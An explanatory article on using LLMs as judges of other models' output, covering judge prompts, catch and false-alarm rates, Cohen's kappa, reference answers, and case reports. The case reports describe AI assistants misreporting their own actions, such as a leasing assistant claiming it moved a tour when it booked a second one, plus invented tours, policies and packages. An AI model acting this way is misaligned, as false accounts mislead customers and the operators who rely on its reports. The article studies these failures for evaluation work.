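# Why LLM judges miss application-specific failures, and when they can be trusted

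## What an LLM judge does and how its verdicts are scored

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade the output of another model or of an application built around one. Companies use judges to decide whether replies from their chatbots, support agents and writing tools are good enough, and researchers use them to compare models. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". In product work, judges tend to miss answers that read well but are wrong about the product, such as a polite, fluent reply promising a feature that the company has never offered.

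Teams use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling the feedback five models wrote on 366 student programs took 200 person-hours. A judge can grade the same amount far faster, and repeat the work for each new version of the product.

Evidence about where judges fail comes from several kinds of work. Practitioners publish case reports, which can establish that a failure happened but not how often. Controlled experiments vary what a judge knows or can see. Other studies compare judges with expert graders, describe support systems already in use, or follow people as they review outputs by hand. Statistical papers cover how to measure a judge's errors and correct for them. All of this work depends on a few basic ideas about what a judge receives, what it returns, and how to compare its verdicts with a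 person's.

### What a judge receives and returns

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the Cs are the candidate outputs and R is the result. The judge grades a single candidate on its own and compares two or more with each other. The result can be a score (including a two-valued one, such as pass or fail), a ranking, or a selection of the best candidates.

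Comparing replies is useful for choosing between models, but a product team usually needs to know whether a reply is acceptable, and for that the judge has to grade it alone. If two replies both promise a service that doesn't exist, one of them still wins the comparison. Hamel Husain, a machine learning engineer, and Shreya Shankar, who teaches a course on AI evaluation with him, recommend a pass or fail verdict on one specific failure at a time. In their FAQ, hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, they advise against 1-to-5 scales, saying that graders disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions.

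Besides the candidate, a judge gets instructions and some or all of the trace, which is the full record of an interaction, including its messages, tool calls, retrieved documents and final answer. The verdict can depend on how much of the trace the judge gets. For example, an agent's message "Your order is cancelled" looks the same whether or not the cancellation went through, and only the tool call earlier in the trace shows which happened. However, the hamel.dev FAQ warns that irrelevant context can make a judge worse, and advises giving each judge only the parts of the trace it needs to check for its particular failure.

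The prompt may also contain a reference, meaning trusted material to check against, such as a correct answer, a policy text or a list of features. A short prompt for a judge of a leasing assistant might read:

> You check replies written by a leasing assistant for apartment buildings. Decide only whether the reply offers or describes a service that the company does not provide.
>
> The company provides only in-person tours, online applications, maintenance requests, and a waiting list for each floor plan.
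>
> Conversation so far: {messages and tool results}
>
> Reply to check: {reply}
>
> First name each service the reply mentions and say whether it is on the list. Then write PASS if every one is on the list, or FAIL if any is not.

The second paragraph of the prompt is the reference. Without it, the judge still returns a confident PASS or FAIL, but it has to guess what a leasing company normally provides.

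Real prompts tend to be longer. Husain's prompt for the software company Honeycomb, printed in hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, is used to grade database queries that a model wrote from plain-English requests. It includes a description of the query language, guidelines for evaluating queries, and example queries with written critiques by Honeycomb's domain expert, Phillip Carter. Like the leasing prompt, it has the judge give its reasoning before its verdict.

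### General qualities and application-specific failures

Li and colleagues sort what judges assess into six attributes: helpfulness, safety and security, reliability, relevance, logic, and overall quality. These attributes apply to almost any text, so evaluation software can include ready-made scores for them.

An application-specific failure is an output that is wrong because of facts or requirements particular to one product. In *How to Master AI Evals*, a recorded interview with Husain and Shankar, Husain reads through traces from Nurture Boss, a leasing assistant for apartment managers. In one trace, the assistant lists apartments in Markdown, which uses asterisks for bold type and square brackets for links. That would be normal in many chat windows, but this assistant was sending text messages, where people would see the raw symbols. In another trace, it books a virtual tour, which the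 property does not offer. Neither reply is rude, incoherent or off topic, so a score for helpfulness or coherence would not necessarily drop.

The distinction between the two is not always clear. A general reliability check that compares an answer with retrieved documents could catch an invented feature if the documents describe what the product does. But the check then relies on product knowledge that somebody supplied, not on general quality alone.

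The hamel.dev FAQ argues that ready-made scores create false confidence when teams treat them as measures of quality, and that teams should instead use them to pick out interesting traces for a person to read. This advice comes from consulting and teaching, and the FAQ describes its views as sharp opinions rather than universal truths. But it is hard to dispute the narrower point that if nobody asked a judge about the product's actual services, it has not checked them.

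### Facts, criteria and ability

An LLM judge may approve a bad output because it lacks the facts, the criteria, or the ability to apply them. Each problem needs a different fix, but people often treat them as the same problem.

Without a list of the company's services, the leasing judge can't work out by reasoning alone whether the company gives virtual tours, because many other companies do. The hamel.dev guide lists this kind of omission among the common mistakes in judge prompts. The expert looked at user metadata or system information when grading, but the examples given to the judge left it out.

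A judge also needs criteria, because it can know everything about the product and still not know what its makers regard as good enough. In one of the Honeycomb examples, a user asked for a count "per hour", and the model wrote a query covering exactly one hour. The expert accepted that the query counted correctly but failed it, reasoning that someone who wants hourly counts needs a range of at least ten hours to see a pattern. That criterion is a view about what users want, so it would not be in a manual for the query language, and the judge could not apply it until the expert wrote it down.

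A judge may also have the facts it needs and still fail to use them correctly. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on faulty student programs. Checking the feedback means reading it against the student's code, the assignment and the failing tests. Some of the invalid feedback referred to code elements that did not exist in the student's program. This resembles the invented feature, except that here the judge can refute the claim by reading the program. Most of the judges recognised less than a quarter of the invalid feedback, while accepting more than 96% of the valid feedback. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and vague criteria may explain some of the misses, so the figures don't isolate ability. Still, they make it hard to believe that supplying the facts is always enough.

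A single false approval does not reveal which of these was missing. To narrow it down, a team can add the list of services and run the judge again. If the verdict changes to a fail, the judge probably lacked the facts. If it doesn't, the team can next try a clearer rule or an example with the expert's critique. *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions Husain published for testing judges, recommends a more capable model when a judge does badly on both good and bad outputs. It suggests splitting the criterion into smaller checks when the judge improves for a while and then stalls.

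### Comparing verdicts with expert labels

To find out how often a judge errs, someone has to grade the same outputs independently. An expert label is a pass or fail verdict by a person who knows the domain and the product. Suppose an expert labels 200 replies from the leasing assistant, failing 20, and the judge then grades the same 200.

| | Expert: fail | Expert: pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: fail** | 15 caught failures | 9 false alarms |
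| **Judge: pass** | 5 false approvals | 171 good outputs passed |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 |

A false approval is a real failure that the judge passes, and a false alarm is a good output that it flags. The *catch rate* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The *good-output pass rate* is the share of good outputs that it passes, here 171 of 180, or 95%. The 75% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 20 failures.

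Each rate is calculated from one column of the table, so neither changes merely because failures become more or less common. But the share of flags that reviewers check and find to be false alarms does change. In this example, the judge wrongly flags only 5% of good outputs, yet 9 of its 24 flags are false alarms. If failures were rarer, false alarms would soon outnumber correct flags.

Which error matters more depends on the product. In *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, Husain and Shankar (2025) say that missing a harmful suggestion is far worse than a false alarm in medical advice, while flagging good work might be the worse mistake for a creative writing assistant.

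Published results rarely use these plain names. They report a true positive rate (TPR) and a true negative rate (TNR), and sources disagree about what "positive" means. Jain and colleagues and *Validate Evaluator* count a valid output as a positive, so their TNR is the catch rate. The hamel.dev FAQ counts an error as a positive, so its TPR is the catch rate. The same leasing judge therefore has a TPR of 95% under one convention and 75% under the other.

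Husain and Shankar have used both definitions of the TPR. In their 2025 article, they define it over outputs that should pass, but a few lines later they call a missed harmful suggestion a "false negative", which fits only the opposite definition. Their later FAQ uses that opposite definition throughout its explanation of the two rates. When a TPR is reported without a definition, readers cannot tell whether it measures how often a judge catches failures or how often it passes good work. *Validate Evaluator* labels the two kinds of disagreement "False Pass" and "False Fail", which avoids this ambiguity.

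### Why raw agreement misleads

The percentage of replies on which judge and expert agree is not a substitute for the two rates, because it can be high even when the judge catches no failures. In the table, they agree on 186 of 200 replies, or 93%. Since only 10% of the replies fail, a judge that passed everything would still agree with the expert 90% of the time. The judge in the table finds three quarters of the failures, yet its agreement is only three percentage points higher. Husain and Shankar give a more extreme example, in which the system succeeds 99% of the time and a judge that always passes is therefore 99% accurate.

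Something similar happens with real judges. About 7.5% of the human-labelled feedback in *Beyond Consensus* was invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the human labels about 91% of the time, slightly less than the roughly 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It measures the agreement between two graders after subtracting what chance alone would produce:

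κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that the numerator is the graders' agreement beyond chance and the denominator is the maximum possible, so kappa is the fraction of that maximum they achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

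Pe is the agreement we would expect if each grader gave verdicts at random but in their usual proportions. The judge that always passes replies and the expert, who passes 90% of them, would both pass a reply 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 of the time and both fail it 0 × 0.1 = 0 of the time, so Pe is 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. The judge in the table, which passes 88% of replies, has a kappa of about 0.64.

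The corrected score depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes an alternative that treats chance as each grader tossing a fair coin, which fixes Pe at 0.5. By that measure, the judge that always passes would score 0.8. To interpret a "chance-corrected" figure, readers need to know which correction the researchers applied.

Kappa can identify a judge that always passes replies, but it still combines both kinds of error into one number. For example, two other judges might grade the same 200 replies, 20 of which are failures. The first catches 11 failures and raises one false alarm, for a kappa of about 0.66. The second catches 19 and raises 17 false alarms, for a kappa of about 0.63. A team worried about invented features would almost certainly want the second judge, but kappa ranks it lower. *Validate Evaluator* therefore uses kappa only to compare two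 human graders and scores judges by the two separate rates.

None of these measures can be better than the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, found agreement between judges and experts ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies. In one study, the same judge scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined six people's ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes. On 45 to 50% of the messages, depending on the criterion, the ratings spanned at least two points of a five-point scale. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently outperform the older judges in the original studies. This is roughly what one would expect if part of the difficulty comes from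 unsettled criteria rather than the judge's ability. Two informed experts should, however, agree on whether a company offers virtual tours.

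## Case reports: product features that did not exist

The Nurture Boss leasing assistant answers messages from tenants and prospective tenants, looks up vacant apartments and books tours. Nurture Boss let Husain, who had worked with the company, teach with anonymised logs of real conversations. In two of the conversations he has shown publicly, the assistant promised a virtual tour at a property that did not offer them.

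### Two visits booked for someone in another state

Husain reads the first conversation aloud in *How to Master AI Evals*. A person in California writes that they want to move to Texas by March 15. The assistant offers to help them look at apartments and says it can schedule a virtual tour. The person asks for nine o'clock the next morning. The assistant calls its scheduling tool and replies that the virtual tour is all set.

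The confirmation gives the date as January 22, 2025. The person points out that today is the 22nd and asks whether the assistant means tomorrow. The assistant says that's no problem and that it has moved the virtual tour to the next day, but in the log it has only called the scheduling tool again.

Husain then gives context that a reader could not get from the conversation alone. The property has no virtual tours, and he doubts that most apartments on the platform have them. The tool books in-person visits and does not move existing bookings, so the second call added a second appointment. Both appointments were with someone who was in California and expected to see the apartment remotely, and Husain thought both would be no-shows.

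Someone who had never heard of Nurture Boss could still find part of this by reading the trace.

| Problem | What any reader can see | What only someone who knows the product can add |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong day | The person asked for tomorrow and got today's date | Nothing more |
| Two bookings | The assistant called the scheduling tool twice | The second call does not replace the first |
| No virtual tour | The assistant offered one, the person accepted, and a booking went through | The property gives tours only in person |

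The last row is the hardest for a judge because everything in the conversation is consistent. Tool calls can expose a false claim that an order was cancelled, but here they make the false answer look better supported, because the assistant said it would book a tour and then booked one.

Other conversations can even mislead a judge about which features exist. In another trace from the same recording, a person asks about a one-bedroom apartment with a study and mentions having seen it "on the virtual tours". They may have meant a video on a website, or a different property, but a model reading that message could reasonably conclude that virtual tours exist.

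### What ChatGPT found in another trace

Husain and Shankar say they often paste a trace into ChatGPT in front of a class and ask whether the assistant was correct. By their account, ChatGPT says yes and misses the problems they noticed. When they tried this again during the recording, on a different Nurture Boss trace, ChatGPT did better than they had led viewers to expect.

In that trace, someone asks for a one-bedroom apartment whose bathroom is not connected to the bedroom. The assistant looks up available apartments and sends three without addressing the condition. The person brings up the bathroom again, with a typo that seems to reverse the meaning. The assistant promises to check but does nothing. It also sends Markdown by text message in this conversation.

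ChatGPT flagged the ignored bathroom request. It also criticized the assistant for not filtering by bathroom layout and for picking out only three apartments. Husain and Shankar questioned the last two criticisms, saying that the tool might not have such a filter and that nobody wants a text message listing every vacant apartment. They added that ChatGPT would not detect the Markdown problem.

The demonstration used one trace, a 2025 version of ChatGPT and a very general question, with no criteria and no reference, so it is weak evidence about a judge that a team has built with care. It does count against the simplest version of the claim, that a model will approve any trace that reads smoothly. ChatGPT's extra complaints suggest that missing product knowledge can produce false alarms as well as false approvals, because a judge that does not know what a tool can do may blame the assistant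 for failing to do something impossible.

The Markdown example is weaker than Husain and Shankar make it sound. According to the system prompt in that trace, the assistant's main job is to respond to text messages, which are commonly known not to display Markdown. A judge that receives the system prompt therefore has enough information to notice the problem. If it still misses it, the judge probably has limited ability or was asked a question too vague to prompt the check. The virtual tour example is different because a judge can't use general knowledge to determine whether one apartment building in Texas gives virtual tours.

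### A bet about the virtual tour

Husain shows the second invented tour in *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, a September 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast. Someone looking for two or three bedrooms and "either one or two baths" asks whether the property provides virtual tours. The assistant replies that it has a three-bedroom apartment with two and a half bathrooms for $2,175, that it has no two-bedroom apartments, and that "We do offer virtual tours." The property again had no virtual tours, but this time the assistant invented them in response to a direct question, so the person had even less reason to doubt the claim.

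Shankar then explains why language models can't replace people in the first reading of traces. She says that when she and Husain ask a model to do it, the model usually reports that the trace looks good, because it lacks the context to recognise a bad product experience. She says she would bet money that ChatGPT, if asked whether this trace contained an error, would say the assistant had done a great job.

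Nobody tried it. Shankar has watched models review many traces, so her prediction deserves some weight, but it is not a test result. Her prediction could also fail for a reason unrelated to virtual tours. The person asked for one or two bathrooms, and the assistant offered two and a half. A strict model might correctly mark that as an error and still accept the promise of a virtual tour, so a proper test would have to record which error the model found.

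The host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked whether an agent might eventually have the necessary context. Shankar said no when it came to writing the first, free-form notes, but she thought models were useful for later work such as sorting those notes into categories. The current hamel.dev FAQ gives models a somewhat larger role. It advises people to annotate at least 30 traces themselves before an agent suggests failures, because early suggestions can bias them and make them miss problems that depend on product context.

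### Why a better model may not help

Shankar's explanation is that the model lacks context. In some cases this sets a limit that no improvement in the model can remove.

Suppose two apartment buildings use the same assistant with the same instructions, but only the first gives virtual tours. At each building, someone asks about seeing an apartment, and the assistant offers a virtual tour in the same words. The judge receives identical text in both cases, even though the reply is good at the first building and a failure at the second.

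The judge's verdict can depend on the text, on what the model learned in training, and on chance. All of these are the same for both buildings. If the judge flags the reply with probability *p* at one building, it must flag it with probability *p* at the other:

P(flag | no virtual tours) = P(flag | virtual tours) = *p*

The left side is the catch rate, and the right side is the false-alarm rate, which is one minus the pass rate for good outputs. Because they are equal, the judge can catch more failures only if its false-alarm rate rises by the same amount.

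This reasoning applies however capable the model is. A stricter prompt, longer reasoning or a majority vote over ten runs may change *p*, but each changes it equally for both buildings. Asking for a probability instead of a verdict doesn't solve the problem either, because a judge could correctly estimate that 20% of these replies are false without being able to identify which ones.

Suppose the same conversation takes place at 1,000 buildings, and 80% of them offer virtual tours. The reply is then good in 800 cases and a failure in 200.

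| How often the judge flags the reply | Failures caught | False alarms | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 800 |
| One time in five | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 680 |
| Half the time | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 500 |
| Always | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 200 |

The number of correct verdicts is 200*p* + 800(1 − *p*), or 800 − 600*p*, so it falls as *p* rises. The judge is therefore most accurate when it passes every reply, which gives it 80% accuracy and a catch rate of zero. Flagging one reply in five, which matches the true failure rate, lowers the accuracy to 68%. A team that kept revising its judge's prompt to raise accuracy on replies like these would push the judge towards approving all of them.

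If only 20% of the buildings offered virtual tours, a judge would be most accurate if it always answered "fail". Its catch rate and false-alarm rate would then both be 100%. Nurture Boss may be closer to this case, given Husain's impression that most of its apartments lack virtual tours. But a single conversation doesn't contain that information, and a judge that treats such tours as standard would pass the reply.

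Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. If a false approval costs the company *M*, a false alarm costs it *A*, and 80% of the buildings offer virtual tours, then passing a reply costs 0.2*M* on average and flagging it costs 0.8*A*. Flagging is cheaper when *M* is more than four times *A*, and in that case the judge should flag every one of these replies. That might be a sensible policy, since it sends each promise of a virtual tour to a person who can look up the building. But a simple search for the words "virtual tour" would do the same job without an LLM judge.

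### When the trace contains a clue

Real traces from two buildings almost always differ in details such as names, rents and questions. The result still holds on average as long as these differences are unrelated to virtual tours, because a judge can't use them to tell good replies from bad ones.

The system prompt in one of Husain's traces includes the property's name, which he replaced with a fictitious one. A judge might be able to work out what tours the property offers if it could look up the real name, or if its model had learned about the property in training. For any other judge, the name distinguishes two traces but gives no information about tours.

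Some clues would be more direct. The scheduling tool's description might specify in-person visits, or the system prompt might list the kinds of tour available. Husain does not say whether the virtual-tour trace contained anything like this. If it did, a judge with the full log could have rejected the reply, and approving it would have been a failure to read or reason. The Nurture Boss case therefore does not prove that no judge could have caught the error. The limit applies to a judge that has no evidence about which tours exist, and somebody has to inspect the judge's input to find out whether it contains any.

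The earlier example shows how ability and information combine. Suppose the tool description says "in person only" for 60 of the 200 buildings without virtual tours, and for no other buildings. A judge that always uses this clue catches those 60 failures without adding false alarms. It has no evidence about the other 140, so it flags them at the same rate *p* as the good replies. Its catch rate is therefore 0.3 + 0.7*p*, and its false-alarm rate is *p*.

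A weaker judge that overlooks half of the descriptions has a catch rate of 0.15 + 0.85*p*. If neither judge raises false alarms, *p* is zero, and the better judge catches 30% of the failures while the weaker one catches 15%. A better model therefore helps, but no model can catch more than 30% without flagging some good replies unless the team gives it more information, such as a list of the tours each building offers.

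### A feature that started to exist

Facts about products also change. Soundslice makes software that turns photographs of sheet music into music people can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025), Holovaty describes how the company began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations among the images users uploaded. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with typed characters, which Soundslice had never supported.

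Adrian Holovaty, who works on the software, was puzzled for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and found it telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it. The company considered putting up disclaimers but decided to build the importer instead, so ChatGPT's advice, which had been false for months, became true.

A judge would have had to fail ChatGPT's advice before the importer existed and pass the same advice afterwards. A model with complete knowledge of the old version of Soundslice would have been confidently wrong about the new one, which is a reason to doubt that more world knowledge alone will solve the problem. If a company changes its product every week, the judge needs a current list of features.

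Soundslice had no LLM judge to test in this case, and ChatGPT was not Soundslice's own assistant. The company found out about the mistake only because people acted on it and their uploads failed.

### Invented policies that reached customers

False statements about policies can do more damage, because customers spend money or cancel subscriptions based on them. The best-documented case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling after a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

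Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid CA$1,630.36 for flights to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An Air Canada representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the company's website. He ordered the airline to pay CA$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of CA$812.02.

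Most of the chatbot's message was true. The reduced fares and the refund form existed, but the chatbot was wrong about when a customer could apply. A general check for helpfulness or clarity would miss that kind of error. The message also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which had the correct rule. A judge that could open the link would have had the evidence to fail the answer, but one that received only the text of the message would not. The hard limit therefore depends on what the judge can look up as well as what the team puts in its prompt.

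Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The decision is good evidence of what a false policy can cost a customer and a company, but much weaker evidence of how language models fail. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still treats the ruling as the start of companies' legal exposure for policies their chatbots invent. PYMNTS also observes that an invented policy looks real to customers when it comes through a company's own support channel. It would also look real to an LLM judge that did not have the actual policy.

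A language model's role is clearer in the case of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere. In April 2025, users found that switching devices logged them out. Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) that those who contacted support got an email from "Sam" describing the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy. eWeek gives the supposed rule as "one device per subscription as a core security feature", relying on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

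The policy did not exist, and Sam was an AI support bot. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell acknowledged on Reddit that the answer was wrong and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. By then the story had spread among developers, and some users were reportedly cancelling their subscriptions, though Goldman gives no number.

Sam's explanation fitted everything the customers had described, since a one-device limit would make them lose access when they changed devices. Many software companies also limit how many devices a customer can use. Someone reading only the emails would therefore have found a reasonable rule and a complaint that seemed to confirm it. A list of Cursor's actual policies would have shown that Sam's answer was unsupported, even before anyone found the bug.

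Neither account mentions an LLM judge, so they don't show whether Air Canada or Cursor used one, or whether one would have stopped the message.

### Finding a failure and counting it

A single verified case is enough to show that a failure occurs. Husain's two traces show that an assistant in real use promised virtual tours that did not exist, and Truell's admission confirms that Cursor's policy was invented. Such cases don't show how common the failure is, because they become public only when someone notices the mistake and reports it. Moffatt, for example, kept a screenshot and brought a claim, but a Cursor customer who believed the one-device rule and accepted it would have had no reason to post anything.

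According to PC Gamer, Holovaty said that Soundslice received around 5 to 10 of the mistaken uploads a day for a month or two, or roughly 150 to 600 in total. That is enough to show that the first one was not a fluke. But we can't calculate a failure rate from it, because we don't know how often ChatGPT gave advice about Soundslice, or how many people received the false advice and never uploaded anything.

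hamel.dev's *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* reports that Nurture Boss's assistant mishandled dates 66% of the time when people wrote things like "two weeks from now". The company's founder and his team found this by annotating dozens of conversations. The figure is more useful because they compared the failures with all the requests of that type that they had read, so it measures how often the assistant failed. The sample was small, and the figure applies to one product at one time. Neither recording gives a comparable rate for the invented virtual tours.

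Measuring how often a judge misses invented features requires knowing the truth about every output, including those nobody complained about. This is difficult with apartment tours, because only the property manager may know the details. It is easier with invented software packages, since researchers can look up each name in a public registry.

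## Experiments on what judges know and what they are given

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) used this kind of check in *Refusing the Impossible* to study how language models respond to programming requests that nobody could satisfy. They wrote 270 of these requests, each with a one-sentence note explaining why it can't be satisfied. Some are impossible in principle, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others name a package, function or language feature that sounds ordinary but doesn't exist. A smaller group contains misspelled package names and similar traps.

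The researchers added 91 solvable requests, most of them small edits of the impossible ones, to identify models that refuse everything. They gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. On the impossible requests, the models wrote code with no basis in reality 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. In the remaining cases, they did something sensible without refusing, such as correcting a misspelled name.

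One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a nonexistent package presented as being on npm, the public registry for JavaScript. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real.

### Larger models and things that do not exist

The largest models did much better than the smallest on theoretical impossibilities, but the gap was smaller on invented packages and features. Model size is measured in billions (B) of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

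| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent packages and features | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Each figure is the share of requests on which the models fabricated an answer. The last column is part of the one before it.

A likely reason for the difference is that textbooks explain why exact counting needs more memory as the data grows, but they don't list nonexistent packages. A model that has never come across a name can't easily tell whether the package is imaginary, obscure or new. The models did notice names that looked wrong, fabricating an answer for 14% of misspelled package names, compared with 94% of correctly spelled but fictional npm packages.

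The models in the table differ in age and compression as well as size. The four smallest date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, and Dasu and colleagues ran the models of up to 32B parameters in compressed form. Comparing gpt-oss 20B with gpt-oss 120B isolates the effect of size better, because the two come from the same family and have similar training. The larger model fabricated less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no less on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

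The one exception was MiniMax-M3, which fabricated on only 31% of the plausible inventions, apparently because it deliberates for much longer than the others. It also used up its whole output allowance on 28 of the 361 requests without giving an answer. So models can get better at avoiding fabrication, but size alone does little. The study included no closed models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

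A judge that can't tell that a package doesn't exist has no grounds for rejecting an answer that uses it. The answer may also contain false reasons to accept it. When someone asked MiniMax-M3 about @secure-io/sanitize, another fictional package, it described the package as a library from Microsoft.

However, the models in this experiment were writing code, not grading it, so 61% doesn't estimate how often a large judge would approve an invented package. In 19% of the fabrications, the model warned that the request might be impossible and then wrote the code anyway. A judge with the same doubts could fail the answer. The wording of the request also mattered, with models fabricating 64% of the time when it was for internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. A judge told to check whether each package exists might be more suspicious than a model helping someone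 finish a task.

A judge could also look the name up in a registry, or a short program could do it without a judge. Either check would miss the 43% of fabrications that used only real code but made false claims about what it did.

### A judge with the reason in its prompt

Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge to grade 6,137 responses, and gave it the request, the response and the note. For a request to use a fictional package, the note said that nobody had published the package, so the judge did not have to work that out.

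To test the judge, one of the researchers labelled 138 responses. The judge caught 42 of the 45 fabrications, a catch rate of 93%, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 93 responses, a good-output pass rate of 95%. These are good results for a kind of error that most of the models in the study made. But the researchers did not run the judge without the notes, so we can't tell how much the notes helped. They also rechecked the labels only where the judge disagreed, which can raise measured agreement but can't lower it.

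Most of the disagreements were about solvable requests where the model had used a real package but invented one of its functions, such as a signing method in jose. The note for a solvable request says only that it can be solved and doesn't list the package's functions, so the judge again had to rely on its own knowledge.

It is unclear whether the judge or the human labels were right in these cases. In five of the eight disagreements, the judge flagged a response that the human labels passed, which counts as a false alarm. But the paper describes the functions as invented, which would suggest that the judge was right to object. Either way, the verdicts were harder to trust in cases the notes did not cover.

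A product team would face the same problem if its reference covered only tours and the assistant invented a parking service. The leasing prompt shown earlier avoids this by stating that the company provides *only* the services on its list, so the judge can treat any unlisted service as nonexistent, provided the list is complete.

The notes could also mislead the judge when a model used its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. If the note said the task was impossible, the judge often recorded a refusal, evidently because the reference had led it to expect one. The researchers had to add a fixed rule for these cases.

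### Questions the judge gets wrong itself

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compares judges with and without reference answers. The researchers wanted to know whether a judge can grade answers to a question it would get wrong itself, and likened this to a student marking an exam without an answer key.

The researchers used 160 difficult questions about business and finance, which they wrote with experts, and 40 maths and reasoning questions from an older benchmark called MT-Bench. Six models answered all of them. Three analysts with finance degrees then labelled each of the 1,200 responses, marking a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. They reached no clear verdict on 13% of the responses, which the researchers dropped.

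Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each had already answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from the ones it got wrong. Each judge graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a correct answer written by a person. The table shows the agreement between judge and analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when the judge graded one response at a time.

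| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference / own / human | Questions it got wrong: no reference / own / human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.21 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.65 |

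Without a reference answer, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. Using their own answers as references helped little or not at all, which makes sense because a judge that compares a response with its own mistake will tend to approve the same mistake. With a correct answer from a person, all five judges reached at least 0.56.

Comparing columns within one half of the table is safer than comparing the two halves. Kappa depends on how many of the responses are correct, and candidates probably do better on questions the judge also gets right. That may be why GPT-4o with human references appears to judge better on the questions it could not answer.

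The reference could matter more than the choice of model. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.54 and 0.56 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 and 0.13 with its own. An average over all questions can hide how much the reference matters. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, includes a judge whose kappa was 0.69 to 0.75 with reference answers and 0.63 to 0.68 without them. If the judge could already answer most of the questions, the gain on the rest may have been much larger than the overall gain.

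A judge can't determine by itself whether a building offers virtual tours, so these results suggest that giving it a correct list of tours would help more than using a better model. But this experiment differs from a product in two important ways.

GPT-4o could in principle have worked out many of the finance answers by reasoning more carefully. The reference supplied missing facts in some cases and made up for weak reasoning in others, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. A list of tours, by contrast, would only supply missing facts.

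Each reference was also a complete answer to the question being graded. Nobody writes such an answer for every live conversation, and a product team is more likely to have a list of features or a policy document. The judge then has to find the relevant line or notice that there isn't one, which the experiment did not test.

References also work better when there is less to interpret. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) gave three models reference answers and compared their verdicts with graduate students' verdicts. Agreement (kappa) reached 0.93 on trivia questions with short answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two of the better results were 0.74 and 0.78. Checking whether "virtual tour" appears on a short list is more like answering the trivia questions, while checking whether a reply respects a two-page refund policy is probably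 more like TruthfulQA.

### Wrong answers in the reference

The MT-Bench questions came with reference answers that GPT-4 had written. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 they wanted to use, they found 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error, so a judge that followed it would have marked correct answers wrong.

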